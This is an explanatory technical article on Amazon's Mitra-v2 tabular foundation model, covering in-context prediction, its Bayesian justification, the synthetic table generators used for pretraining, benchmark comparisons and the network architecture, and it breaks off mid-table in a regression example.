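# Mitra-v2: Amazon's tabular foundation model trained on synthetic data

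## What Mitra-v2 is and how it predicts from a table

Mitra-v2 is a neural network from Amazon that predicts missing values in one column of a table. A user supplies some rows with that column filled in and others with it blank, and the network predicts each blank value. It has about 77 million parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that determine its output. Amazon pretrained it entirely on artificial tables that a program generated at random. Researchers call such a network a tabular foundation model because it can make predictions on a new table that it wasn't built for. Amazon published the weights in early September 2026. In November it announced that the model leads its class on TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark of 51 real datasets.

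### The prediction task

A lender's records show the shape of the problem. The figures are invented.

| Applicant | Income ($) | Debt ($) | Years in job | Housing | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 4,000 | 8 | Owner | No |
| 2 | 31,000 | 19,000 | 1 | Tenant | Yes |
| 3 | 45,000 | 7,500 | 3 | Tenant | No |
| 4 | 28,000 | 12,000 | 2 | Tenant | Yes |
| 5 | 54,000 | 15,000 | 6 | Owner | No |
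| 6 | 39,000 | 18,000 | 2 | Tenant | ? |

Each row is one applicant. The columns from income to housing are the features, which the lender knows when deciding whether to lend, and the last column is the label. Five loans have ended, so their labels are known, and the lender wants to predict the label for the sixth. This is a classification task because the label takes one of a fixed set of values. If the last column held the dollars lost on each loan, the task would be regression, which means predicting a number.

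Gradient-boosted trees have been the standard tool for this work for about twenty years. A decision tree splits the rows by simple thresholds, such as debt above $10,000 or less than three years in the job, and attaches a prediction to the end of each branch. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) attributes the dominance of these methods largely to their short training times and robustness.

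Boosted trees train quickly, and most of the work is in preparing the data and tuning the model. An ensemble fitted to loans can't predict hospital admissions, so for each new table the analyst has to prepare the columns, choose the number and depth of the trees, test each choice on held-out rows, and fit again. Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*, a tutorial for database researchers, describe this work as still intensive after decades of progress. Tuning alone can take hours. When Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared their network with tuned rivals in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, they allowed up to four hours of search per method on each dataset. They scored each candidate setting by five-fold cross-validation (fitting on four fifths of the rows, testing on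 the remaining fifth, and rotating). Prior Labs, which makes a competing product, also says in its *TabPFN-2.5 Model Report* that boosted trees often give unreliable uncertainty estimates.

Little carries over from one table to another, partly because tables share no vocabulary. The number 40 may be an age in one table and a temperature in the next, whereas a word means much the same thing in different documents. A general-purpose language model does not solve this problem. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Czarnecki (2026) gave a leading model whole tables as text and had it predict in a single pass without tools. Its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, which did not happen with any of the other eight methods.

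### Predicting from rows in the input

A tabular foundation model can make predictions from a new table without being fitted to it. Its weights are already trained, and it takes the table as input. This is called in-context learning, and it works as follows on the loan table.

1. The user divides the table in two. Applicants 1 to 5, whose labels are known, become the support rows. Applicant 6 becomes a query row.
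2. Both groups enter the network together, the support rows with their labels and the query row with its features only.
3. Inside the network, information passes between rows through attention, an operation that updates the representation of one item with a weighted mix of the others. In the original TabPFN, support rows attend to one another and query rows attend only to support rows, so the prediction for one applicant does not depend on who else is waiting for an answer.
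4. The network outputs a probability for every possible label of every query row: for applicant 6, perhaps 0.88 for default and 0.12 for repayment.

For regression, Mitra-v2 divides the target's range into 1,000 bins and outputs a probability for each. The single-number prediction is the mean of that distribution, according to AutoGluon's *Mitra-v2 Regressor*, the public page for the regression weights.

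None of these steps changes the weights. If the user replaces the loans with hospital patients, the same network makes predictions for the patients. Amazon Science's *Mitra*, the 2025 announcement of the first version, describes prediction "without gradient updates", which are the small corrections to the weights through which neural networks usually learn. Using the model this way is called zero-shot prediction.

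A fitted tree ensemble no longer needs its training table, but an in-context model has to process the support rows again for each new batch of queries unless the software saves the intermediate results. By saving them, Hollmann and colleagues cut the time for a prediction from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, using a table of 10,000 support rows and 10 features.

Mitra-v2 works zero-shot, but Amazon's benchmark scores come from briefly fine-tuning eight copies of the network on the new table and averaging their predictions. The released code for this procedure, AutoGluon's *mitra-finetune*, still follows the pattern of in-context learning. Its "fit" command only stores the table, and the computation starts when the user asks for predictions.

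### Why practice on random tables helps

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the best available explanation of why a network trained on synthetic tables could be useful to a lender. The paper introduced prior-data fitted networks, the family that includes TabPFN and Mitra.

Suppose an analyst could list every mechanism that might have produced the loan table and attach a probability to each before looking at the data. That list, with its probabilities, is a prior. Bayesian prediction then takes two steps. The analyst reweights each mechanism by how readily it would have produced the support rows, and then averages the mechanisms' predictions for the query row under the new weights. In symbols,

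$$p(y \mid x, D) \;\propto\; \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(D \mid \varphi)\, p(\varphi)\, d\varphi$$

where $D$ is the set of support rows, $x$ the features of the query row, $y$ its unknown label and $\varphi$ a mechanism. The last factor, $p(\varphi)$, is the mechanism's prior probability, $p(D \mid \varphi)$ is the probability that it would produce the support rows, and $p(y \mid x, \varphi)$ is its prediction for the query. The integral adds up over all mechanisms, and the result is known as the posterior predictive distribution.

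For example, a toy prior might contain only two mechanisms, each with probability 0.5. Under the first, an applicant whose debt exceeds 40 per cent of income defaults with probability 0.9, and any other applicant with probability 0.1. Under the second, every applicant defaults with probability 0.5. All five labelled applicants had the outcome that is more likely under the first mechanism, so the probability of their labels is 0.9⁵, about 0.59, under the first mechanism and 0.5⁵, about 0.03, under the second. After reweighting, the first mechanism has 95 per cent of the weight. Applicant 6 owes 46 per cent of income, so the predicted probability of default is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.88.

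A realistic prior includes infinitely many mechanisms, and nobody can compute the integral exactly. But sampling from it is easy. A program picks a mechanism at random and uses it to generate a table, which is why the developers of these models call a random table generator a "prior". In each training step, the program generates a table and hides some of its labels, the network outputs probabilities for the hidden labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. Training repeats this step millions of times.

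Minimising the average penalty moves the network's output towards the Bayesian prediction. If the toy generator ran for long enough, it would produce the five labelled applicants and the sixth applicant's features many times, sometimes from one mechanism and sometimes from the other. The hidden label would be "default" in 88 per cent of those cases, so the output with the lowest average penalty would be 0.88. Müller and colleagues proved that, in general, the average penalty equals the expected cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch between two distributions) between the true posterior predictive distribution and the network's output. If the network is flexible enough to represent the true distribution, the weights that minimise the penalty reproduce it exactly.

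Real networks have finite size and finite training, so the match is approximate. In tests on Gaussian processes, a class of smooth random functions for which the exact Bayesian answer is computable, the network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the true ones. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues trained the first Mitra on an objective of the same form (*MITRA*, 2025), so the argument also applies to it.

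The theorem guarantees good predictions only on tables from the generator, and real loan books do not come from the generator. If the generator rarely or never produces anything resembling them, the network can do Bayesian inference well and still predict poorly because its priors are wrong for that data. How well the priors suit real data depends on their design and has to be tested. Fine-tuning on a real table also moves the weights away from the solution that the theorem describes, so the Bayesian interpretation fits zero-shot use better than it fits the procedure behind Amazon's scores.

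### From TabPFN to Mitra-v2

TabPFN, which researchers in Freiburg and Berlin posted in July 2022, was the first of these networks to seriously compete with boosted trees. Hollmann and colleagues trained it for 20 hours on eight graphics processors, using about 9 million synthetic tables. On 18 small datasets, it outperformed boosted trees, and in under a second it roughly matched automated systems that had an hour for each dataset. It worked only on small tables, with at most 1,000 training rows, 100 features and 10 classes, and the columns had to be numerical with no missing values.

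The second version, TabPFNv2, appeared in *Nature* on 8 January 2025. It accepted categorical columns and missing values, added regression, and raised the intended range to 10,000 rows and 500 features. On classification datasets within that range, it did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. It was trained on around 100 million synthetic tables.

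Amazon released Mitra-v1 in July 2025 as part of version 1.4 of AutoGluon, its open-source framework for automated machine learning. AutoGluon's *What's New* lists it as one of five new model families in that release, along with TabPFNv2. Mitra-v1's architecture contained little that was new. *Mitra*, by Zhang, Robinson and colleagues (2025), published in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, argued that the field had concentrated on architecture and neglected the synthetic data. The researchers trained the model on a mixture of priors that combined random causal graphs with random tree models. With ensembling and fine-tuning, Mitra-v1 had an average rank of 7.2 across three collections of classification datasets, against 8.0 for the best TabPFNv2 configuration. The margin was modest, but it came more from the change in training data than from a new design.

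More tabular foundation models followed in 2026. In February, *TabICLv2* (Qu, 2026) presented a model it described as better, faster and open. Prior Labs released TabPFN-3, Google Research released TabFM, and LG released EXAONE Tabular, all before Mitra-v2 was released in September. By the end of that month, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular Sets a New Accuracy-Efficiency Frontier for Tabular Prediction* (Qu, 2026) had announced NVIDIA's model. People outside machine learning have also begun to try these systems. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found TabFM more accurate than several tree-based models at forecasting changes in company earnings, though some of the tree-based models were faster.

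### What Amazon released and what it claims

Mitra-v2 is two networks with nearly the same design, one for each kind of task. Amazon put out three things under the Apache-2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification:

- the weights, with 75.7 million parameters in the classifier and 76.7 million in the regressor;
- the code for prediction and fine-tuning;
- the TabArena results for each separate split of the data into training and test rows, 594 for classification and 222 for regression.

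An accompanying technical report describes how Amazon generated the training tables and trained the networks, but the release does not include the generators, their configurations or the pretraining code. TabICLv2's developers promised to release both their data generator and their pretraining code after the weights. Outsiders can run Mitra-v2 on any table and compare the scores with Amazon's, but they cannot repeat the pretraining or change one part of the synthetic data to see what it contributes. They therefore depend on Amazon's account of why the second version improved on the first.

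The new classifier weights load directly into AutoGluon, but according to AutoGluon's *Mitra-v2 Classifier*, the framework's standard fine-tuning settings differ from those used to produce the benchmark results.

Amazon made its public claim for the model on 10 November 2026, two months after the release, in a post on its research blog. In the summary line of that post, *Mitra-v2*, Kong (2026) credits a broader mix of synthetic data with enabling the model to "adapt to new tables without new models" and to "lead the single-model field on the TabArena benchmark". The term "single-model" excludes systems that combine many different models, but includes those that average several copies of one network. "Without new models" is only loosely true, since the benchmark procedure fine-tunes eight copies for every table, though the user doesn't have to design a model and train it from scratch. The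 page for the classifier weights makes a weaker claim, "state-of-the-art accuracy at the level of TabFM and EXAONE Tabular", which describes a tie at the top, with a wide margin only over TabPFN-3.

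## Generating the synthetic tables

Amazon pretrained Mitra-v2's classification model on roughly 28.7 million tables, all produced by seven random generators. The model's accuracy on real tables depends heavily on which generators Amazon chose.

### Why the tables are artificial

One reason to use synthetic tables is that researchers who pretrain on real ones have only small collections to work with. For example, *FTFM* (Grabocka, 2026) used 123 real tables to help train a new tabular model. A generator can make a new table for every training step, in whatever size its designers want, and nobody has to label the data.

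Synthetic tables also reduce privacy risk because they don't describe real people, whereas many of the most useful real tables hold personal records, such as loans and diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues list lower privacy risk and less need for costly labelled data as benefits of their approach.

Artificial tables also keep test data out of training. If a benchmark dataset is among the pretraining tables, a model can score well on it by remembering the answers. Grabocka had to drop 15 of his 123 tables because they overlapped with benchmarks. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, point out that no evaluation dataset can have contributed to their pretraining, since a program generated all of the data. (Google has not documented TabFM's training data, so nobody can check this for TabFM.)

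The guarantee covers only the pretraining data, not the design choices behind it. Amazon picked the first version's generators partly by testing how well networks trained on their data predicted real benchmark datasets, so some information about those datasets influenced the design. But a handful of such choices can't encode the answers for individual rows, so the effect should be much weaker than that of training on the test data.

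### Two ways to make a labelled table

In a structural causal model (SCM), each variable is a function of its parent variables plus some randomness, and no chain of causes leads back to its own start. Mitra's base SCM generator comes from the original TabPFN. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, describe how it uses a neural network with random weights, which nobody ever trains, as the causal model:

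1. The program creates a random network with several layers.
2. For each row of the table, it draws random values for a few root causes.
3. It passes these values through the layers and adds Gaussian noise at each one, so that every unit in the network has a value for that row.
4. It picks some of the units as the table's columns and another as the label.

For a classification task, the program also converts the label's numerical values into classes.

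These columns are related because they share ancestors. The label can come from anywhere in the network, so some features are causes of it and others are effects. Real tables also contain both. In hospital records, for example, smoking is a cause of lung disease and a cough is an effect. The units that the program doesn't pick act as unrecorded circumstances.

A tree-based generator starts with columns of noise and puts all the structure into the label. Zhang and colleagues fill the numerical columns with independent Gaussian values and the categorical columns with random categories. Four of their five tree generators then make the label as follows:

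1. The program creates a first table in which both the features and the labels are random, with no relation between them.
2. It fits a tree model to this table. There is no real pattern to find, so the model picks up accidents of the noise and becomes an arbitrary set of threshold rules.
3. It draws new random features for a second table.
4. It runs the fitted model on the second table, stores the predictions as labels, and throws the first table away.

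Four of the generators each fit a different model: a single decision tree, a random forest, extra trees (a forest with more randomness in its thresholds) or gradient boosting. The fifth, the directly sampled random forest, builds its trees without fitting. It picks a random column and threshold for each split, assigns classes to the leaves in rotation, and labels each row by a majority vote of several such trees.

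Tree generators produce the abrupt, rule-like boundaries that boosted trees handle well, but the columns they generate are unrelated to one another. SCM generators produce related columns and usually smoother boundaries.

### How Amazon chose the first mixture

Earlier developers had combined SCMs with one kind of tree without explaining much about why it helped. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out what makes a generator worth including. They trained six networks, each on tables from a different generator, then tested every network on new tables from all six generators and on 66 real classification datasets from the TabRepo collection.

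Their main score was AUC. With two classes, this is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Write $G_{ij}$ for the AUC of the network trained on generator $i$ and tested on tables from generator $j$, and $P_i$ for its AUC on the real datasets. The three criteria are:

- performance, meaning a high $P_i$;
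- diversity, meaning a low $G_{ii}$, because a generator with varied tables remains hard to predict even for a network trained on it;
- distinctiveness, meaning that networks trained on the generators already in the mixture do badly on the new one's tables.

For distinctiveness, the best generator to add to a mixture $M$ is the one that achieves

$$\min_{j}\;\max_{i \in M}\; G_{ij}.$$

Diversity and distinctiveness are useless without the first criterion. A generator that labelled its rows by coin flips would score an ideal 0.5 on both, but a network could learn nothing from it.

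The table below gives the scores and the Elo ratings from the ablation study, in which the researchers added generators to the mixture one at a time. Elo ratings are computed from pairwise wins and losses, here between the variants in the study. The confidence intervals are about 6 points either way.

| Generator | AUC on real data | AUC on its own tables | AUC of the SCM-trained network on its tables | Elo alone | Elo combined with SCM |
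|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | 0.857 | 0.830 | – | 1000 | – |
| Directly sampled forest | 0.849 | 0.984 | 0.960 | 899 | 1058 |
| Extra trees | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.751 | 883 | 1063 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.892 | 855 | 1028 |
| Decision tree | 0.839 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 840 | 1025 |
| Random forest | 0.831 | 0.761 | 0.708 | 815 | 1005 |

The SCM is clearly the best single generator, and adding any of the tree generators to it either improves results or does no harm. Adding extra trees gains 63 points, which fits the theory because they do fairly well on real data and the SCM-trained network predicts them poorly.

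The criteria explain two other rows less well. The random forest is the most diverse and distinctive of the tree generators, yet it adds only 5 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its weak performance on real data, but its AUC on that data is only 0.008 below the decision tree's. The directly sampled forest looks almost redundant, since the SCM-trained network already scores 0.960 on its tables, yet its result is within the margin of error of extra trees. The paper gives no formula for weighing the criteria against one another, which makes them less useful for predicting such results than for explaining them afterward.

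Adding gradient boosting to the SCM and extra trees raised the rating to 1076, the highest in the study. The full set of six generators rated 1062. Amazon released the full set because it represents the family of tree models more completely and did slightly better with little data. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the support rows, the full mixture rated 700 and the three-generator mixture 681. With all the rows, the full mixture rated 1227 and the three-generator mixture 1234.

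Ratings stayed between 1029 and 1040 when the SCM generated 40 to 70 per cent of the tables. Amazon used 50 per cent. The rating fell to 983 without any tree generators and to 888 without the SCM.

### The Hybrid SCM

Mitra-v2 keeps all six generators and adds a seventh, the Hybrid SCM. To make each table for the classification model, the program draws one generator with these probabilities:

| Generator | Probability |
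|---|---|
| Base SCM | 0.35 |
| Hybrid SCM | 0.35 |
| Five tree generators | 0.06 each |

The Hybrid SCM therefore made about ten million of the tables, and the tree generators' share fell from half to 30 per cent.

The older generators each use one kind of function throughout a table, but real tables often mix several. Bouadi and colleagues, who introduced the Hybrid SCM, give the example of clinical data, where doctors may assign treatment by threshold rules while the underlying biology varies smoothly. The Hybrid SCM can put both kinds of function in one causal graph. Tao and colleagues describe their version in detail.

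1. The program draws a graph of three to seven nodes, numbered from 0. Node 0 holds the root causes. Each later node has the node just before it as a parent, which makes a chain, and each earlier node becomes an extra parent with probability 0.4. These extra links are skip connections.
2. It gives each node $i$ a random width $d_i$. For every row of the table, the node will hold a list of $d_i$ numbers, written $h_i$.
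3. For each node after the first, it picks a mechanism $f_i$ at random. The options are a random neural network, a decision tree, extra trees, a random forest, a convolution (which combines neighbouring inputs), a Gaussian process (a smooth random function) and a vector autoregression (which computes each value in a series from earlier ones).
4. It puts the numbers from all the node's parents side by side and applies the mechanism. Call the result $\mathrm{raw}_i$.
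5. If the node has more than one parent, the program also multiplies each parent's numbers by a random matrix $W_{ij}$, which turns a list of length $d_j$ into one of length $d_i$. An operator $\phi_i$ then combines everything:

$$h_i = \phi_i\big(\{\mathrm{raw}_i\} \cup \{W_{ij}h_j : j \in \mathrm{pa}(i)\}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of node $i$. The program picks the mechanism $\phi_i$ at random from a mean, a weighted sum, a small neural network, a product and a maximum. A parent can influence the node both through $\phi_i$ and directly, through its own linear projection.

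6. It standardises each node's output, scales the numbers by random importances, and normalises the result.
7. It chooses the features and the target from the numbers in all the nodes. It may choose at random, or it may use one of two methods that favour variety: grouping similar candidates by k-means clustering, or picking candidates that lie far from those already chosen.
8. For classification, it cuts the target at quantiles of its values and makes each slice a class. It also turns some of the numerical features into categories.

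### A four-row example

A graph with four nodes has three possible skip connections: from node 0 to node 2, from node 0 to node 3, and from node 1 to node 3. Each appears with probability 0.4, so the graph has 1.2 of them on average. A seven-node graph has 15 possible skip connections and averages six. Suppose only the connection from node 0 to node 2 appears in the four-node graph, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.14.

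Let node 0 hold two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and let every other node hold one. The mechanisms below are much simpler than the ones actually drawn, and the example leaves out the rescaling in step 6.

- Node 1 draws a decision tree. It outputs 2 if $a$ is above 0. Otherwise it outputs 0 if $b$ is above 0, and −1 if not.
- Node 2 draws a neural network, here with a single unit that outputs $a - b + h_1$ or zero, whichever is larger. This node has two parents, so it also needs projections. The random matrices give $a + b$ for node 0 and $0.5h_1$ for node 1, and the operator is the mean.
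- Node 3 draws a smooth function, the cosine of node 2. It has one parent and needs no projection.

| Row | $a$ | $b$ | Node 1 | Mechanism of node 2 | Projection of node 0 | Projection of node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.67 | −0.10 |
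| 4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.47 | 0.89 |

Now suppose the program picks node 2 as the target and $b$, node 1 and node 3 as the features. It cuts the target at the median to make two classes and turns node 1 into a category. The network in training receives only this:

| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | P | 0.24 | High |
| 2 | 0.4 | Q | 0.96 | Low |
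| 3 | 0.8 | P | −0.10 | High |
| 4 | −0.6 | R | 0.89 | Low |

The variable $a$, which causes every other variable except $b$, is missing from the table, much as an applicant's spending habits are missing from a lender's records. Feature 3 separates the classes perfectly, even though it is an effect of the target, not a cause. If row 4 is the query row, the network has to infer "Low" from the other three rows. The tables used in training have the same form, but with hundreds or thousands of rows and up to 50 features.

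### How much the Hybrid SCM helps

Bouadi and colleagues at Lexsi Labs built the Hybrid SCM as one stage of a larger generator called O'PRIOR. Later stages add missing values, skewed columns and noise, and make the query rows differ from the support rows. Each node in O'PRIOR's graphs holds a single number, whereas Amazon's nodes hold lists. Amazon also added the linear projections that run alongside the mechanism.

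To measure the effect of the training tables alone, Bouadi and colleagues trained the same small network architecture on 40,000 tables from each of several generators, keeping the optimizer and training budget fixed. They then computed the average AUC on 21 classification datasets from TabArena and 31 from another collection, OpenML-CC18.

| Training tables | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
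| TabPFN's original generator | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICLv2's generator | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| SCMs with one kind of mechanism per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Hybrid SCM only | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Both kinds of SCM | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Full O'PRIOR | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Mixing mechanisms within a table greatly improved scores on both collections. The later stages were less successful. Adding strong realism (the missing values, skew and noise) to the simpler SCMs raised the TabArena score from 0.788 to 0.832. When the mix already included the Hybrid SCM, strong realism barely changed the TabArena score and lowered the score on the other collection from 0.831 to 0.801. Bouadi and colleagues suspect that the training budget was too small, since a network needs more examples to learn from more varied data.

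The budget also limits what Amazon can learn from the experiment. The network trained on tables from TabPFN's generator did barely better than guessing here, yet the original TabPFN did well with about 9 million tables from that generator. With 40,000 tables, the test mostly measures how quickly a network learns from each generator. Mitra-v2's classifier trained on about 700 times as many, and the advantage of the Hybrid SCM could be much smaller at that scale. Amazon's own results don't show whether it is, because the company changed the table sizes, the optimizer and the fine-tuning along with the generators.

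Tao and colleagues also plotted samples of Hybrid SCM tables in two dimensions. Tables with up to 16 features formed rings, filaments, curved surfaces and compact clusters, while those with 17 to 50 features mostly formed dense blobs. The plots are weak evidence about whether the wider tables are less varied, because reducing as many as 50 dimensions to two loses a lot of structure.

### Changes that made no difference or did harm

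Amazon set the mixture weights by hand, and Tao and colleagues say the weights may not be the best ones. They tried others, which they don't list, and found accuracy "essentially unchanged". Changing the SCM's share also had little effect in Mitra-v1. Drawing the number of support rows on a logarithmic scale, which produces more small tables than drawing it uniformly, made little difference either.

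Columns in real tables tend to be more strongly correlated than those in Amazon's synthetic ones, so in a third experiment the team continued pretraining on tables with correlations closer to real data. Counterintuitively, accuracy fell across the regression datasets. The model had already finished its main training, and the result might differ if such tables were included from the start. Bouadi and colleagues count realistic correlations as a strength of O'PRIOR, which matched the correlations in four real datasets better than TabICLv2's generator did. But they compared complete generators, so they can't tell how much of their accuracy came from the correlations.

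Changing the mixture during training may still help. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, adjusted the generator during training to produce more of the tables that were difficult for the model. With fewer than 100,000 extra tables, this improved TabPFNv2's normalised AUC by up to 6 per cent. Tao and colleagues cite the result as a reason to tune the mixture, but leave the tuning to future work.

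### What outsiders can reconstruct

Amazon has not released the generators, and the published description omits details such as the range of node widths and how often each mechanism appears. Outsiders could use the description to write a similar generator, but they couldn't reproduce the original exactly.

In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared the generators behind four models. They could run the original code for TabICL and TabICLv2, but had to approximate Mitra's generator (most likely the first version) from the paper. They described each table by 21 statistics, such as the share of missing cells and the balance between classes, and counted how many real benchmark datasets had a close match among 1,024 synthetic ones.

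TabICLv2's generator had the best coverage, matching 58 per cent of TabArena's classification datasets, and the approximation of Mitra's generator came second. Models with better coverage also tended to predict better, but mainly because TabICLv2 led on both counts. The link mostly disappeared once the researchers allowed for each model's average coverage. TabICLv2 is a strong model on TabArena as a whole, even though 42 per cent of the classification datasets had no match. This suggests that a network can do well on tables unlike those it trained on, at least as these 21 statistics measure likeness.

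### Would real tables be better?

Some developers do pretrain on real data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews the two main examples. Real-TabPFN's developers started with TabPFNv2, which had been trained on synthetic tables, and trained it further on selected real tables from the public repositories OpenML and Kaggle. TabDPT's developers used only real tables, hiding columns and training the network to fill them in. Both groups suspected that real tables contain patterns that no current generator produces. According to the review, this is especially important for lenders, because their data on defaults and losses may have a structure that general-purpose generators miss.

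The best evidence for training on real data is Real-TabPFN's improvement over TabPFNv2 in classification, since the architecture stayed the same. The improvement shows that real tables added something TabPFNv2's synthetic data lacked, though a richer generator might have supplied it too. Qu reports that TabICLv2, trained on synthetic tables and not tuned, beat RealTabPFN-2.5, a later model in the Real-TabPFN line that was trained on real data, tuned and ensembled. In Amazon's September 2026 run of TabArena, the two scored almost the same, at 1,568.5 and 1,568.9 Elo.

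Models with purely synthetic pretraining also reached the top of that ranking. Mitra-v2 rated 1,774.6 and EXAONE Tabular 1,749.4, against 1,437.0 for TabDPT. Amazon fine-tunes Mitra-v2 on each dataset's real training rows before evaluation, but EXAONE Tabular has no such step, so fine-tuning can't fully explain the high ratings. The models also differ in architecture and size, and the ranking can't show whether adding some real tables to its pretraining would improve Mitra-v2. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) describes another model with purely synthetic pretraining, which uses only SCM tables and a filter that rejects any table whose features don't help to predict the label.

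Grabocka combines the two approaches. His model trains first on synthetic tables from TabICLv2's generator. In the later stages, each batch comes from that generator or from the real corpus with equal probability. Only 108 real tables were left after he removed the overlaps, so training repeats the same ones many times during those stages, while the generator keeps producing new tables.

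## Building and training the network

Mitra-v2's classification network has the same design and number of parameters as Mitra-v1's. Amazon retrained it on larger and more varied tables with a different optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights. The regression network also has a new output stage.

### One table through the network

The loan table from the introduction has six applicants and four features, or 24 cells. Five of the labels are known. Tao and colleagues describe a network that would process the table as follows.

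1. Preprocessing software sets the scale of each column from the support rows and applies the same scale to the query row. With ordinary standardisation, applicant 6's income of $39,000 becomes −0.38, because the five labelled applicants earn $44,000 on average with a standard deviation of about $13,000.
2. The network converts each cell, separately from all the others, into a list of 512 numbers known as an embedding.
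3. It embeds each known label in the same way and adds it to that applicant's row. Applicant 6 gets a mask instead, a placeholder that stands for an unknown label.
4. The embeddings pass through 12 layers, and each layer applies attention twice. Attention across rows works within one column, so that applicant 6's debt takes in information from the other applicants' debts. Attention across columns works within one row, so that applicant 6's debt takes in information from the same person's income, job history and housing. After each of these steps, a small feed-forward network transforms every embedding on its own.
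5. The output head turns the final representation of applicant 6 into probabilities.

Alternating between attention across columns and attention across rows lets the network combine features. Once attention across columns has mixed an applicant's income into the embedding of their debt, the next layer's attention across rows can compare applicants by debt relative to income. Each labelled row includes its label, so the network can also use the outcomes of the applicants who most resemble applicant 6.

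For each attention step, the network computes three shorter lists from every embedding, $a_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$. (Their usual names are query, key and value, but this "query" has nothing to do with query rows.) The update to cell $i$ is

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_i \cdot b_j / \sqrt{128})}{\sum_l \exp(a_i \cdot b_l / \sqrt{128})}$$

where $j$ and $l$ run over the cells in the same column or the same row. A large product $a_i \cdot b_j$ gives cell $j$ a large weight. The network has four attention heads, which do this in parallel with 128 numbers each, so that one can follow a different pattern of similarity from another.

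Nearly all the parameters are in these layers. Each attention step has four matrices of 512 by 512, about 1.05 million weights, and each feed-forward network expands a list from 512 numbers to 2,048 and back, which takes about 2.1 million. Two of each make 6.3 million per layer, or 75.5 million in 12 layers, out of a total of 75.7 million. (Zhang and colleagues put Mitra-v1 at 72 million, but Tao and colleagues give 75.7 million for both versions, which fits the arithmetic better.)

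Amazon kept 12 layers because of a test on the first version. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 layers on 45 million tables each. Deeper networks learned faster and ended up more accurate, but the gains began to level off beyond 12 layers.

There is some evidence that attention in two directions improves performance. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on the same mixture of generators that has one embedding per row and attends only across rows. In zero-shot tests on 137 real classification datasets, the two-way network had an Elo rating of 1015 and the one-way network had 894. The two-way network also had about twice as many parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

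The design requires a lot of computation on large tables. Qu gives the computation for attention between individual cells as proportional to $n^2m + nm^2$ for $n$ rows and $m$ columns, because the network compares all the rows once for every column. TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single embedding before comparing rows, which reduces the computation to $n^2 + nm^2$. On a table with 50 columns, comparing rows then takes one-fiftieth of the computation.

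### Why the order of rows and columns doesn't matter

If the lender sorts the applicants by income or moves the debt column to the front, Mitra-v2's predictions stay the same. This is because the weights in the attention formula depend only on the contents of the cells, and a sum has the same value in any order.

Language models use attention too, but their developers add a signal to each word to mark its position, because word order matters in a sentence. Mitra-v2 has no such signal, which suits tables because the order of their columns is usually arbitrary.

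The drawback is that the network can tell columns apart only by their contents. Qu warns that when a network embeds each feature separately, features with similar distributions can get nearly the same representation. TabICLv2 reduces the problem by embedding features in overlapping groups of three and by adding the label to every feature at the start, since two similar-looking columns often relate differently to the label. Mitra-v2 also brings in the labels at the start but doesn't group columns.

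A class such as "default" might be numbered 0 or 1, and the network has a separate embedding for each number. To keep the network from depending on such conventions, Amazon randomly shuffled the class numbers during pretraining and sometimes flipped the sign of numerical features.

### The output heads

For classification, the head is a single linear layer that produces ten scores, one for each possible class, which the software converts to probabilities. (A table with more than ten classes needs an extra procedure at prediction time.) Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

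$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_j \mid D, X)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $D$ is the labelled support rows, $X$ is the features of the $n$ query rows, and $y_j$ is the hidden label of query row $j$. If the network gives applicant 6 a 0.88 probability of default, the penalty is 0.13 if the applicant defaults and 2.12 if not. The loss adds up these penalties over the query rows, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over random tables.

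Mitra-v1's regression network produced one number per query row and was trained to minimise squared error. Mitra-v2 treats each of its 1,000 bins as a class, so the same cross-entropy loss applies. The new head adds about a million parameters, as expected for 1,000 bins that each need 512 input weights and 512 output weights.

A smaller version with five bins shows what the change adds. Suppose a lender wants to predict the loss on two loans, and the network produces these probabilities:

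| Loss | Midpoint | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|---|
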